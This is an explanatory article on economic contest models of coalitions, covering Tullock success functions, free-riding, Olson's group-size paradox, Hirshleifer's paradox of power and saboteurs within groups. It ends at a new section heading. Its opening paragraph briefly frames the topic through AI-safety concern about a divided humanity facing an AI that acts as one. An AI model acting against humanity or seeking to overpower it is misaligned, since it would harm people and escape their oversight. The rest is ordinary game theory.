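# Unified against divided sides: contest and conflict models of coalitions

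## Unified and divided sides: the basic concepts

Contest and conflict models describe rivals who spend resources against one another. Some deal with coalitions, in which several actors face a common opponent without a common commander. Economists study coalitions with game theory and laboratory experiments, military analysts with equations for how forces wear each other down, and political scientists with records of interstate and civil wars. All three groups ask how much of its advantage in size a coalition keeps when its members decide separately. Writers on AI safety ask a version of this question about a divided humanity facing an AI that acts as one.

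If nine equal actors face an opponent as strong as one of them, then under one command they could pool all their resources, use them where they matter and outweigh the opponent nine to one. If they decide separately, they still have nine times the opponent's resources, but only part of that may reach the fight. Each can hope that the other eight will carry the burden, and each may keep something back in case an ally turns on it. Some of what they do send may arrive late or at the wrong place.

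### Contests, effort and equilibrium

*Experimental Research on Contests* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee, 2024) defines a contest as a situation in which rivals try to win a prize by spending resources that they cannot get back, whether they win or lose. Economists call whatever the rivals spend "effort", including money, time and soldiers. War is a contest by this definition, as are publishing a scholarly article and competing for a Michelin star, two examples from *An Introduction to Contests*. An ordinary auction is not, because losing bidders keep their money.

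To say anything precise, a modeller needs a contest success function, a formula that turns the efforts of both sides into a probability of winning. The simplest one comes from the economist Gordon Tullock's work on lobbying for government favours. If one side's effort is X and the other's is Y, the first side wins with probability

p = X / (X + Y).

Suppose each of the nine spends one unit and the opponent also spends one. The nine then win with probability 9/10. If only three of their nine units reach the fight, the probability is 3/4. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) notes that extra effort always helps under this formula, but by less and less. Against an opponent who spends one unit, a second unit of effort raises the chance of winning from 50% to 67%, while a ninth raises it only from 88.9% to 90%. Other versions add an exponent, called the decisiveness of the contest, which makes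 an advantage in effort count for more or less. *The theory of contests* points out that p can also be read as a share of the prize instead of the chance of winning all of it. The two readings are equivalent for players who care only about their average winnings.

So far the efforts have been given, but in most of the models the players choose them. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which each player's choice is the best available given the others' choices. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, work this out for two equal rivals. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and each rival's payoff is its chance of winning times 100, minus its effort. In equilibrium both spend 25, and each wins half the time and nets 25 on average. A rival who spent 30 would win 54.5% of the time and net 24.5, and one who spent 20 would net 24.4, so neither gains by changing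 its effort. Both would do better by splitting the prize and spending nothing, which would give them 50 each. But if one side spent nothing, the other could take the whole prize with a tiny effort, so the deal does not hold unless somebody enforces it.

In that calculation, Garfinkel and Skaperdas treat each rival as a "unitary actor", even if it is really a tribe or a nation. A side is unified if one decision-maker chooses its whole effort, or if its members behave as if one did. On a divided side, the members share an opponent but choose their efforts separately. The distinction has little to do with how well the members get on. Nine conscripts who loathe one another are still a unified side if they all obey one general.

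### What the nine are fighting for

How much division harms a side depends heavily on whether the prize is public or private. Each member of the winning side enjoys the whole of a public prize, regardless of how many members there are. If nine countries fight off an invader, for example, each keeps its independence without reducing that of the others. The winners must divide a private prize, such as captured land or money.

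Bloch (2010), in *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, sets up a single model that covers both kinds and can easily be applied to nine against one. Let V₁ be the value of victory to whoever decides on an extra unit of effort on the first side, and V₂ the same for the second side. With the formula above, an extra unit of effort brings a gain of V₁Y / (X + Y)² on the first side and V₂X / (X + Y)² on the second. If a unit of effort costs 1, a player keeps adding effort until this gain has fallen to 1. In equilibrium both gains equal 1, so V₁Y = V₂X, and the ratio of the efforts, X / Y, equals the ratio of the deciders' values of victory, V₁ / V₂.

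With a prize of 100, victory is always worth 100 to the single opponent. Its value to the nine depends on who decides and on the kind of prize. If the prize is public, a commander acting for all nine values it at 900, while a member deciding alone counts only their own 100. If the prize is private and the winners will split it equally, a member deciding alone values victory at 100/9, or about 11. If the winners will fight one another over the prize afterwards, they will put so much effort into that second fight that each expects a net gain of only 1/81 of the prize. Solving for the efforts gives the following results.

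| Prize and decision-making on the side of the nine | Total effort of the nine | Effort of the single opponent | Chance that the nine win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public prize, one command | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Public prize, separate decisions | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Private prize, one command | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Private prize, separate decisions, equal split | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Private prize, separate decisions, winners fight over it | 0.015 | 1.2 | 1.2% |

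In the second row, the nine lose their whole advantage. Each of them wants to win as much as the opponent does, but none takes into account that its effort also helps the other eight. The third row shows that even a perfectly unified nine does no better than the opponent when the prize is private, because 100 units of land or money are worth no more in total to nine people than to one. The difference between the 90% at the top and the 10% near the bottom therefore comes partly from the type of prize and partly from division.

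The figures also depend heavily on the assumption that every unit of effort costs the same. If costs instead rise with the square of effort, nine small contributions cost much less than one large one. The same model then gives the divided nine a 75% chance of winning a public prize and a 50% chance of winning a private prize split equally. It is hard to check how costs rise with effort in any real conflict.

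### Coordination loss and usable share

A side's potential strength is the strength its members would have under one command. Coordination loss is the part of that strength that is lost because the members do not act as one. The usable share is the fraction that remains, so a usable share of 1 means no loss.

If strengths are fixed and nine actors with one unit each can use a share u of their strength, they bring 9u units to the fight. Against an opponent with one unit, their probability of winning under this formula is 9u / (9u + 1). This is 90% at u = 1 and still 75% at u = 1/3, when the coalition wastes two-thirds of its strength. It falls to 50% only at u = 1/9.

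When effort is a choice, a coalition's chances depend on the opponent's reaction as well as on its usable share. With the public prize in the table, division cuts the effort of the nine from 81 to 25, a usable share of about 0.31. If the opponent had stayed at 9 units, the nine would still have won 74% of the time. But the opponent now finds more effort worthwhile and raises its own to 25, which makes the odds even. With the private prize split equally, division cuts the effort of the nine from 25 to 1, a usable share of 0.04. The opponent then needs less effort and drops from 25 to 9, which leaves the nine with a 10% chance of winning. If it had kept spending 25, they would have won about 4% of the time.

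### Where the strength goes

Coordination loss has four main sources.

Free-riding means contributing less than is best for the group, because the other members also bear the cost and share the gain. *Entry and disclosure in group contests* (2025) treats it as a fundamental difference between contests among groups and contests among individuals, and Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that it gets worse as groups grow. Baik and Lee's *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (2025) models two groups and finds one type of equilibrium in which only the member who values the prize most spends anything. That member spends until one more unit of spending is worth exactly what it costs. That unit is worth less than it costs to every other member, so they spend nothing.

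Members of a coalition may also have to guard against their allies. *Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts* (Münster, 2004) models people who divide their resources among productive work, the struggle with the other group and a struggle within their own. Resources used in the internal struggle can't be used against the other group.

A third source is an aggregation rule under which uneven effort weakens the side. An aggregation rule combines the members' efforts into the side's strength, and *Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta, 2015) describes three common ones: the sum of the efforts, the smallest effort and the largest. If the nine each defend one stretch of a wall and the enemy needs only one breach, the smallest effort determines the side's strength. When eight of them put in 1.1 units each and the ninth puts in 0.2, the total is 9, the same as if everyone had put in 1, but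 the wall is only a fifth as strong.

Finally, the members may fight separately in time or place, so that the opponent never has to face their combined strength. *Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games* (2026) gives an example of separation in place. Two players face the same adversary on different sets of battlefields, and whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it. One player has a budget of 0.4 and battlefields worth 12 in total, while the other has 1.6 and battlefields worth 10. In some versions of this game, one player can give the other part of its budget and both end up better off, because the adversary shifts its attention away from the giver. In almost all versions, the two can form an alliance that raises their combined payoff. Separate players have to agree on a transfer first, while a single commander would simply make it.

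All four assume that the members at least want their side to win. Baik and Lee drop that assumption. Their example is a region competing to host an airport that some of its residents would hate. In a second type of equilibrium in their model, the only active member of each group is the one who would suffer most from winning, and that member exerts effort to make the group lose.

### What models, experiments and wars can show

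A researcher can use a model to show what follows from a set of assumptions. The 90% and 50% above follow from the formula, the prize and the cost of effort, but they are not evidence about whether real conflicts fit that formula. Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote in 2006 that they knew of no empirical estimates of contest success functions for conflict, whereas economists had long fitted production functions to data. The models are more useful for finding which assumptions matter, such as the cost of effort, than for predicting a particular war.

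In the laboratory, a researcher can change one thing, such as the size of a group, hold the rest fixed, and observe effort directly. Outside the laboratory, an observer usually sees only performance, which, as Sheremeta notes, mixes effort with ability and luck. In some of the experiments Sheremeta reviews, groups spent up to five times the predicted amount and few members free-rode, contrary to the theory. This is a reason to be cautious about the table's more pessimistic rows. But the subjects were playing for modest sums, and their behaviour may not carry over to governments deciding whether to risk an army.

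Wars involve real stakes, but their records often contain only the outcome and not the effort behind it, as Chowdhury and colleagues point out. States and rebel groups also do not join coalitions at random. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) let people in an experiment choose whether to ally, and found that weakly motivated players had reason to join an alliance and rely on others, while strongly motivated players preferred to stand alone. If states behave similarly, coalitions will look weak partly because less motivated states join them, and a researcher who compares coalitions with single states will overstate the harm done by division. Deterrence causes a different problem. In one model that Bloch surveys, an ally that is willing to fight signals this by signing a treaty, and the challenger then does not attack. A list of wars would omit coalitions that prevented war in this way.

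Estimates of how often allies fulfill their commitments depend on how one counts. Bloch reports a 1980 estimate that only 27% of allies did so. Later researchers checked the exact conditions under which each treaty obliged an ally to fight, and put the figure closer to 75%.

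## How extra strength turns into winning, and when the weaker side catches up

Under the simple formula p = X / (X + Y), the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two efforts. Some conflicts may reward an advantage much more than this, and others less. Economists therefore often use a more general version, the ratio form:

p = X^m / (X^m + Y^m).

The odds of winning equal the effort ratio X / Y raised to the power m, where m is the decisiveness of the contest. An effort ratio of 3 gives odds of 3 to 1 (a 75% chance) when m = 1 and 9 to 1 (90%) when m = 2.

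| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with 1.1 times the opponent's effort | With 3 times | With 9 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.5 | 51% | 63% | 75% |
| m = 1 | 52% | 75% | 90% |
| m = 2 | 55% | 90% | 99% |
| m = 10 | 72% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| No limit (all-pay auction) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Decisiveness is low when luck matters a lot. Suppose each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. Garfinkel and Skaperdas cite Jia, who showed that a particular distribution of the random factor gives exactly the ratio form, with a higher m meaning less noise.

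As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the side that puts in more effort always wins. The contest is then an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays their bid and only the highest bidder gets the prize. Two equal rivals cannot settle on fixed efforts. If the prize is worth 100 and one of them spends 40, the other does best by spending slightly more, and the first has then wasted 40. Each has to keep its effort unpredictable. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that Lanchester's equations for attrition in battle are another case of this limit, because the larger force (adjusted for fighting quality) is certain to win.

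### A side that spends nothing

Under the ratio form, a side that spends nothing loses everything to an opponent who spends anything at all. The same is true in the all-pay auction. Hirshleifer thought this unreasonable as a general rule. A nation that surrenders may well keep something, since the victor has to find the spoils and carry them off, which is costly even when nobody resists. He proposed a second formula, the difference form, also called the logistic form:

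p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(Y − X))).

Here k plays the same role as m in the ratio form. This formula results if luck is added to effort instead of multiplying it. A side that makes no effort can therefore sometimes win through good luck, whereas multiplying its effort by luck would always give zero. With k = 0.04, a side that spends nothing against an opponent's 50 units has a 12% chance of winning, or gets 12% of the prize.

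The two forms also respond differently to scale. At m = 1, the ratio form gives the stronger side a 75% chance of winning whether the efforts are 3 against 1 or 150 against 50. The difference form with k = 0.04 gives it 52% in the first case and 98% in the second.

Peace and surrender can be equilibria under the difference form, but not under the ratio form. Under the difference form, if neither side is spending anything, a small first unit of effort raises a side's chance of winning only slightly above 50%. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 100 to both sides and k is 0.04. The first unit of effort is then worth no more than it costs, so neither side spends anything. In another, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side spends about 66, and the second surrenders but still keeps about 7% of the prize. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on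 the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) later showed that the difference form always has exactly one equilibrium, which can be peace, submission, insurgency or war.

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit open battlefields where both sides are well informed and their weapons keep working. He expected the difference form to fit conflicts with places to hide, poor information, and victors who get tired or distracted. A weak side prefers the second kind of conflict.

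### The paradox of power

Both formulas take effort as given, but a side with more resources does not necessarily put more of them into fighting. Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer or smaller contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones because they have reason to fight harder.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas set out a simple version of his model. Two sides, each acting as one, have resources R₁ and R₂, which they divide between fighting and production. Their output goes into a common pool of R₁ + R₂ − F₁ − F₂, where F₁ and F₂ are their fighting efforts. Each side's share of the pool depends on these efforts according to the ratio form.

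Let p₁ and p₂ be the two shares. If the first side moves one unit from production to fighting, its share rises by mp₁p₂ / F₁. But the pool shrinks by one unit, of which it would have received p₁. It keeps moving units until the gain equals the loss:

(mp₁p₂ / F₁) × pool = p₁, so F₁ = mp₂ × pool.

The same reasoning for the second side gives F₂ = mp₁ × pool. Dividing one equation by the other gives F₁ / F₂ = p₂ / p₁. If the first side fought harder than the second, it would therefore have to end up with the smaller share, which the ratio form rules out. The efforts must be equal, and so must the shares. Setting both shares to 1/2 and solving gives

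F = m(R₁ + R₂) / (2(m + 1)).

The richer side could put more into fighting, but it already gets half of a pool that consists mostly of its own production, and more fighting would shrink that pool. The poorer side has little production to give up and a lot of the other side's production to gain.

The poorer side must have enough resources for F, which it does as long as the richer side has no more than (m + 2) / m times as much. When m = 1, this limit is 3.

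Suppose that m = 1 and the two sides have 100 and 50. Each spends 37.5 on fighting, so the richer side puts 62.5 into the pool and the poorer side puts in 12.5. The pool is then 75, and each side gets 37.5. Both would have been better off producing with everything they had and keeping the results, so the poorer side catches up here only because the richer side loses more.

When the sides start with 90 and 10, the poorer side would like to match its opponent's spending on fighting but can't, so it spends all 10. The richer side's best reply is to spend about 21.6 on fighting, which leaves a pool of 68.4 to divide. The richer side gets 68% of the pool, or 46.8, and the poorer side gets 21.6, more than twice what it started with. Hirshleifer called it the strong form of the paradox when the sides end up with equal shares, and the weak form when the gap only narrows, as it does here.

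The ratio of 90 to 10 is also the ratio of nine equal actors to one. If both sides had put everything into fighting, the richer one would have won 90% instead of 68%. Both sides are unified, so division did not cause the drop. A large coalition that does worse than its resources suggest may likewise have had better uses for them than fighting.

### When fighting is highly decisive

A higher m hurts the poorer side in two ways. It lowers the limit (m + 2) / m from 3 at m = 1 to 2 at m = 2 and 1.5 at m = 4, so the poorer side has to start closer to its rival to draw level. It also magnifies whatever lead remains once the poorer side can no longer match the richer side's effort. The model gives the following results for sides with 90 and 10.

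| Decisiveness | Richer side's fighting effort | Richer side's share of the pool | What the poorer side ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.5 | 16.2 | 56% | 32.4 |
| m = 1 | 21.6 | 68% | 21.6 |
| m = 2 | 22.4 | 83% | 11.2 |
| m = 3 | 20.8 | 90% | 6.9 |
| m = 4 | 19.2 | 93% | 4.8 |
| No limit (all-pay auction) | just over 10 | 100% | 0 |

The paradox ends at about m = 3, where the richer side ends up with the same 90% share it started with. Beyond that point the richer side gets relatively richer, as Hirshleifer also found for sufficiently decisive conflicts, and it needs less effort to do so. In the limit, it only has to commit slightly more than the poorer side's 10, and it keeps nearly 80.

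### How much depends on the assumptions

The paradox depends on letting each side choose how much to fight. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead simulates fighters on a grid who must all stake the same fraction of their resources. If two neighbours have the same number of fights, one with nine times the other's resources puts in nine times the effort and, at m = 1, wins 90% of the time.

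Exact equality also requires that the two sides' outputs simply add up. *The Paradox of Power* (Heley 2022), which reconstructs Hirshleifer's model in code, uses a more general formula in which one side's production can make the other's more valuable. Garfinkel and Skaperdas warn that the equal-effort result may not hold in that case. They also show that a difference in productivity can strengthen the paradox. If one side produces twice as much per unit of resources and m = 1, the less productive side puts 41% more into fighting and gets 59% of the pool, because it gives up less output by fighting.

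The assumption that both sides choose at the same moment matters little at m = 1. Suppose the richer side commits F₁ first, and the poorer side sees this and responds. The poorer side's best reply is √(F₁(R₁ + R₂)) − F₁, or everything it has if that is less. Anticipating this reply, the richer side still does best by committing 37.5 in the first example and 21.6 in the second. It also gains nothing by letting the poorer side go first. In a contest close to an all-pay auction, however, a richer side that moves first can settle the outcome by committing slightly more than its rival owns.

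Whether the outcome can be divided matters more. If the winner takes everything, the poorer side in the second example gets nothing about two times in three, so it has not caught up in any ordinary sense. A government that cares mainly about survival would not treat that gamble as equal to a sure 32% of the pool.

The model also ends after one round, with both sides still in existence. If the loser can be eliminated, the winner gains security and all later production as well as today's pool, so the stakes are much higher. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* help show the effect of higher stakes, using a model in which two nations with separate resources fight over an outside prize and m = 1. Each nation spends a quarter of the prize's value if both have that much, however rich either of them is. If the prize is worth 100 and the poorer nation has only 4 units,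 it spends all 4. The richer nation then spends 16, even if it has a thousand, and wins 80% of the time.

The richer nation stops there because the prize isn't worth more effort. If the prize is valuable enough, both sides spend all they have and their rewards are proportional to their resources, a result the lecture notes call "scarcely paradoxical". For sides with resources of 90 and 10, this happens once the prize is worth 1,000 or more, and the richer side then wins 90% of the time. The paradox of power therefore applies much better to limited disputes, such as one over a border province, than to wars of survival. In such a war, a unified larger side has no reason to hold back if it recognises the stakes in time.

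### Estimates and experiments

The size of m is therefore an empirical question, and the evidence is thin. Hirshleifer cites T. N. Dupuy's 1987 study of combat between Allied and German forces in World War II. In Dupuy's curves, additional strength brought increasing returns up to a point close to equal forces, and diminishing returns after that. Dupuy attributed the small gap between that point and equality to the German army's better unit effectiveness. Hirshleifer took the curves as support for the difference form, in which the turning point lies exactly at equality. In the ratio form it always lies lower, at 58% of the opponent's effort when m = 2 and 98% when m = 10, so Dupuy's curves could also fit a ratio form with a very high m.

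Economists have since fitted contest success functions to battles from seventeenth-century Europe and World War II, using a formula that includes the ratio and difference forms as limiting cases. These estimates have a selection problem because commanders choose how many troops to commit. A general with excellent troops may attack with fewer and still win. Troop numbers will then seem to matter less than they do, and the estimate of m will be too low.

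The value of m can also be much higher for a war than for its individual battles. Suppose one side has 1.5 times the other's effort in every battle and m = 1, so it wins each battle 60% of the time. If the battles are independent and the war goes to whoever wins most of 25, that side wins the war about 85% of the time. A single contest with the same efforts would need an m of about 4.2 to give the same result. A low estimate of m from battle data can therefore be consistent with highly decisive wars, in which a poorer side has little hope of catching up.

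*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) reports the main laboratory test of the paradox. The results, from 24 experiments with 279 subjects, supported it. Later laboratory work suggests that the paradox might also occur because people with large budgets care less about further gains and so fight less hard. Since the researcher fixes the formula in such experiments, they cannot show how decisive a real war would be.

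## Free-riding and group size

In the paradox of power, the larger side acts as a single unit. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) instead deals with large groups whose members decide for themselves. Olson wrote that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests", a claim economists now call the group-size paradox. Pecorino (2025), in *Group size paradox*, describes its main political implication, which is that concentrated interests are likely to beat diffuse ones because they are better at organising political action.

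Esteban and Ray, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, find two reasons behind Olson's claim. In a larger group, a member who holds back seems to make less difference to the result. If the prize is at least partly private, each member also gets a smaller share of it. They quote Vilfredo Pareto's example of a protectionist measure that costs a thousand people one franc each and brings one person a thousand francs. Pareto expected the one person to fight hard for the measure, the thousand to resist weakly, and the measure to pass.

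### Effort per member and effort in total

Both reasons concern the effort of a single member, but a side's chance of winning depends on its total effort. If nine members each put in a third of what a lone actor would, their side still puts in three times as much as the lone actor. Whether a larger group does worse therefore depends on how fast effort per member falls as the group grows.

Suppose a group of n equal members puts in X units of effort in total and a single opponent puts in Y. The group wins with probability X / (X + Y), and victory is worth v to each member and V to the opponent. For a player already putting in x units, the marginal cost, or the cost of each small extra unit, is x^a. The exponent a is the elasticity of marginal cost, so a 1% rise in effort raises marginal cost by about a%. If a = 0, costs are linear and every unit costs the same. If a = 1, costs are quadratic,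 and marginal cost is ten times as high at 10 units of effort as at 1.

As before, each member adds effort until the gain from a little more equals its cost. If the members share the work equally, each puts in X / n, so

vY / (X + Y)² = (X / n)^a.

For the opponent, the same reasoning gives

VX / (X + Y)² = Y^a.

Dividing the first equation by the second and collecting the efforts on one side gives

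X / Y = (n^a · v/V)^(1/(1+a)).

In *Group Size, Collective Action and Complementarities in Efforts*, Cheikbossian and Fayat (2018) derive a more general formula for two divided groups. It gives the same odds when one group has a single member and efforts are simply summed.

In a group of nine, each member's gain from winning, v, equals V if the prize is public and V/9 if it is private and split equally. Under one command, all nine members' gains count, so 9v replaces v. With a public prize, X / Y is then 9 for any value of a.

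| Elasticity of marginal cost | Private prize, separate decisions | Public prize, separate decisions | Public prize, one command |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 (linear costs) | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| a = 0.5 | 32% | 68% | 90% |
| a = 1 (quadratic costs) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| a = 3 | 75% | 84% | 90% |

A group can free-ride heavily and still benefit from its size, as the efforts behind the nine's 75% chance of winning show. If a public prize is worth 100 and costs are quadratic, a lone actor facing one equal opponent puts in 5 units. Each of the nine puts in only 1.4, but together they put in 13, and the opponent cuts its effort from 5 to 4.3. Under a commander, the nine would put in 27 in total. Their usable share, the ratio of 13 to 27, is therefore about 0.48, compared with 0.31 when costs are linear.

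Changing the decisiveness m does not change X / Y, as long as the players can still settle on fixed efforts, but the odds of winning become (X / Y)^m. With quadratic costs, a public prize and m = 2, a divided side of nine wins 90% of the time, and a unified one would win 99%.

### How steeply the cost of effort rises

The even odds for a public prize with linear costs are a special case of an older result. Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg (1990), in *Rent-seeking for pure public goods*, first showed that two groups competing for such a prize have the same chance of winning, whatever their sizes. Each member of the larger group does less, which exactly cancels the group's advantage in numbers. Many economists concluded that Olson was right about private prizes but wrong about public ones.

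Esteban and Ray showed in 2001 that the disadvantage of larger groups in contests for private prizes also depends on linear costs. If the elasticity of marginal cost is always above 1, a larger group has a better chance of winning even if the prize is purely private. If the elasticity is exactly 1, as with quadratic costs, the larger group has a better chance if the prize is at all public, and the groups have equal chances if it is purely private. In Pareto's example, where a measure gives one person what it takes from a thousand others, the thousand would have a 0.1% chance of stopping it with linear costs and a 50% chance with quadratic costs.

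When the elasticity is below 1, Esteban and Ray find that a larger group has a better chance of winning if the public part of the prize makes up at least 1 − a of what each member stands to gain. Suppose each member of the winning side gets a public benefit worth 20 and an equal share of a private benefit worth 80, while a single opponent would get the full 100. With a = 0.5, the public part must be at least half of each member's gain. This happens once the group has four members, since each member's private share is then 80/4 = 20. The group's chance of winning falls from 50% with one member to 46% with four, then climbs back to 50% with sixteen and reaches 62% with a hundred.

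The theorem matters only if marginal costs rise, and Esteban and Ray argue that they usually do. People have only 24 hours in a day, so each extra hour spent on a cause displaces something more important than the last. The marginal cost of giving money would not rise if a group could borrow as much as it liked at a fixed interest rate, but lenders rarely allow that. Esteban and Ray therefore expect poorer people, who give time and find it hard to borrow, to form broad lobbies, and richer people, who give money, to form narrow ones. Countries at war probably face rising costs too, because they have to draw the last recruits from farms and arms factories.

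Esteban and Ray also see a conflict between Olson's claim and the old advice to divide and conquer. If small groups were generally more effective, splitting an enemy into smaller groups would make it more dangerous.

Larger groups still suffer from coordination loss. In the table, the divided nine do worse than a unified nine at every value of a. Larger groups do better here because they can divide the work among more people. If a single opponent could hire eight helpers who cost no more than the effort they put in, it could also spread its work over nine people. With quadratic costs, the divided nine's chance of winning would then fall from 75% to 50% for a public prize and from 50% to 25% for a private one. The theorem's favourable result for large groups is therefore much weaker when the opponent is an organisation with nine employees than when it is one person.

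A group can also win more often without its members being better off. Esteban and Ray prove that members of larger groups always get less when the prize is purely private. In the quadratic example with a private prize of 100, both sides win half the time, but each of the nine group members nets 5.4 while the opponent nets 37.5.

A group might reduce free-riding by giving a larger share of the prize to members who do more. In *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests*, Nitzan and Ueda let each group choose how much of the private part of the prize to divide equally and how much in proportion to effort. In their model, marginal costs rise with effort, and the group-size paradox disappears unless the prize is purely private. Groups still do not reward effort as strongly as they could, because members competing for shares may work harder than is good for them. This remedy requires something divisible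 to share, so a coalition whose only prize is its members' independence cannot use it.

### The cost of taking part at all

The models so far let members contribute as little as they like at almost no cost. In practice, even a small contribution may require someone to learn about the issue, travel to a meeting or equip a unit. *The Group Size Paradox Revisited* (Pecorino and Temimi, 2008) changes Esteban and Ray's model from a contest to the ordinary provision of a public good, then adds a small fixed cost of taking part. With this cost, large groups provide nothing, as Olson claimed, if members' shares shrink fast enough as the group grows.

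A fixed cost has a similar effect in the contest above. Suppose that a group has a hundred members, the prize is worth 100, costs are quadratic, and anyone who takes part also pays 1.2. If the prize is private, each share is worth only 1, so nobody takes part, even if doing so would make victory certain. If the prize is public, there is an equilibrium in which nine members take part and the other 91 do not. The group then wins 75% of the time, compared with 91% without the fixed cost. In Pareto's example, a fixed cost of just over a franc would keep all thousand losers from taking part.

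*Public good provision with participation costs* (Conlon and Pecorino, 2022) shows that a large enough group will not provide the good if each person's benefit from a fixed total contribution falls to zero as the group grows, even slowly. The gain from contributing then also falls to zero, so it eventually drops below the fixed cost and nobody contributes. This result does not apply to a benefit that every member enjoys in full, regardless of numbers. It corrects Pecorino and Temimi's further claim that large groups would keep providing the good if rivalry was low enough.

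Repeated dealings could help, since members can punish free-riders by withdrawing cooperation later. Pecorino and Temimi (2007), in *Public good provision in a repeated game*, found that small fixed costs still make cooperation collapse in large groups that lobby for tariffs. But when members valued the good directly, in another version of the model, cooperation could survive even though the good was fully rival.

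Larger groups can also do worse when each member must either contribute or not, so that they cannot divide the work into small shares. Nöldeke and Peña study a public good that a group gets only if enough members contribute. In the best equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, the chance of success falls as the group grows. For example, suppose that a group needs two contributors and contributing costs a fifth of what the good is worth to each member. The group succeeds 96% of the time with three members, 80% with nine and 73% with a hundred, because each member becomes more inclined to leave the job to others. Real people may be less calculating, since Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2018) found in the laboratory that groups of up to 100 could still provide a public good as small groups did.

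### When survival is a public prize

Given these results, it matters whether survival is a public prize for a coalition fighting for it. Survival is a public prize if victory would save every member, including those who did not fight, and defeat would doom them all.

This is often only partly true. A member may be able to hide, surrender on good terms or make a separate peace. The v in the formula is the difference in value to a member between victory and defeat, so someone who values survival at 100 but has a 60% chance of surviving defeat has a v of only 40. If all nine members have a v of 40 and the opponent still values victory at 100, the coalition's chance of winning falls from 50% to 29% with linear costs and from 75% to 65% with quadratic ones. An opponent can therefore weaken a coalition by offering its members tolerable terms. But the members have to believe the offer, and they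 may doubt it because there may be nobody left to enforce it after a complete victory.

Survival also becomes partly a private good if victory does not leave room for everyone. If nine groups are fighting over shelters that can hold only three, a tenth group makes each one's prospects worse. And if the opponent would attack the members one at a time, those furthest away may hope it will stop before reaching them.

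The chance of winning also depends on the opponent's stakes. If the members are fighting for their lives and the opponent for a modest gain, v may be several times V. When v is 100 and V is 25, the nine divided members win 80% of the time with linear costs and 86% with quadratic costs.

Very high stakes can eliminate free-riding in a small coalition. Suppose costs are linear, and each of the nine members has 10 units, as does the opponent. If survival is worth 1,000 to everyone, each member's best choice is to commit all 10 units even if the other eight do the same. The nine then win 90% of the time without a commander. With ninety-nine members instead of nine, the coalition still commits only 90 of its 990 units in total, so its chance of winning stays at 90%. A single command would raise it to 99%. Even so, a coalition that already outweighs its opponent nine to one has little left to gain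 from extra members.

This calculation assumes that the members know what is at stake. If they think the threat is probably exaggerated and so value survival at only 100 each, while the opponent values victory at 1,000, they put in a total of about 22 units and their chance of winning falls to 68%. A commander with the same mistaken belief would still have them put in 85 units, and they would win 89% of the time.

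### Members with different stakes

Members of real coalitions rarely value victory equally. With linear costs, only the member who values it most contributes, as in Baik and Lee's model of two groups. Suppose a public prize is worth 100 to one of the nine, 50 to each of the other eight and 100 to the opponent. The member who values it at 100 spends 25, the others spend nothing, and the side has a 50% chance of winning. The result would be the same if the other eight each valued the prize at 99 or at 1.

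A side like this is fragile because it depends on how much one member can contribute. If the keenest member has only 10 units, the others start contributing, but add only 1.1 units between them. The opponent puts in 22, and the side's chance of winning drops to 33%.

With quadratic costs, every member contributes in proportion to how much they value victory. The keenest member then contributes twice as much as each of the others but only a fifth of the total, and the side wins 69% of the time. *Group specific public goods, orchestration of interest groups with free riding* (2009) also allows members to value victory differently, and links the level of free-riding to how quickly the returns to effort diminish.

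Military alliances show some of the same imbalance. Bloch describes 1966 work in which Olson and Richard Zeckhauser treated collective security as a public good. They predicted that an alliance would spend too little on defence and that its larger members would pay more than their proportional share. Spending by NATO members supported the prediction about shares, with the United States paying a disproportionate amount. These data do not show how much stronger NATO would have been under a single government.

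### Members who want their own side to lose

Some members may be worse off if their side wins, such as a faction that expects the enemy to put it in power. In Baik and Lee's model, each member can work for their own side or sabotage it, and sabotage subtracts from the side's effort. No member does both in equilibrium.

Sabotage depends on how much members would lose from their own group's victory. Suppose that the keenest member of each group values the prize at 100, and that one unit of sabotage cancels one unit of effort. If no member would lose more than 50, there is an equilibrium without sabotage. If the worst-affected member of each group would lose at least 200, the only effort in equilibrium is sabotage. In between, the groups cannot settle on fixed efforts.

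Baik and Lee assume that both groups contain potential saboteurs. A unified opponent has none, so their equilibria do not apply directly to nine against one, but an individual saboteur's reasoning does. Suppose that the keenest of the nine and the opponent each spend 25 units of effort. Cancelling the first of the group's 25 units lowers its chance of winning by about 1 percentage point, while cancelling the last lowers it by almost 4. A saboteur therefore does best by cancelling either everything or nothing. Cancelling everything takes 25 units of effort and removes a 50% chance of victory, so it is worthwhile for any member who would lose more than 50 from victory. If sabotage is twice as effective as ordinary effort, that threshold falls to 25. This example shows an incentive to sabotage but is not an equilibrium, because the other players would then want to change their own efforts.

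Free-riding limits sabotage too, since only the member with the most to lose from victory acts. But one saboteur may be enough, and a larger side is more likely to include one. If one in a hundred potential members has that much to lose, a side of nine has about a 9% chance of including at least one of them, and a side of a hundred has about a 63% chance. Baik and Lee also assume that everyone knows what victory is worth to everyone else, so their model leaves out secret saboteurs and the effort loyal members would put into finding them.

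## Whether the sum, the weakest or the strongest member decides

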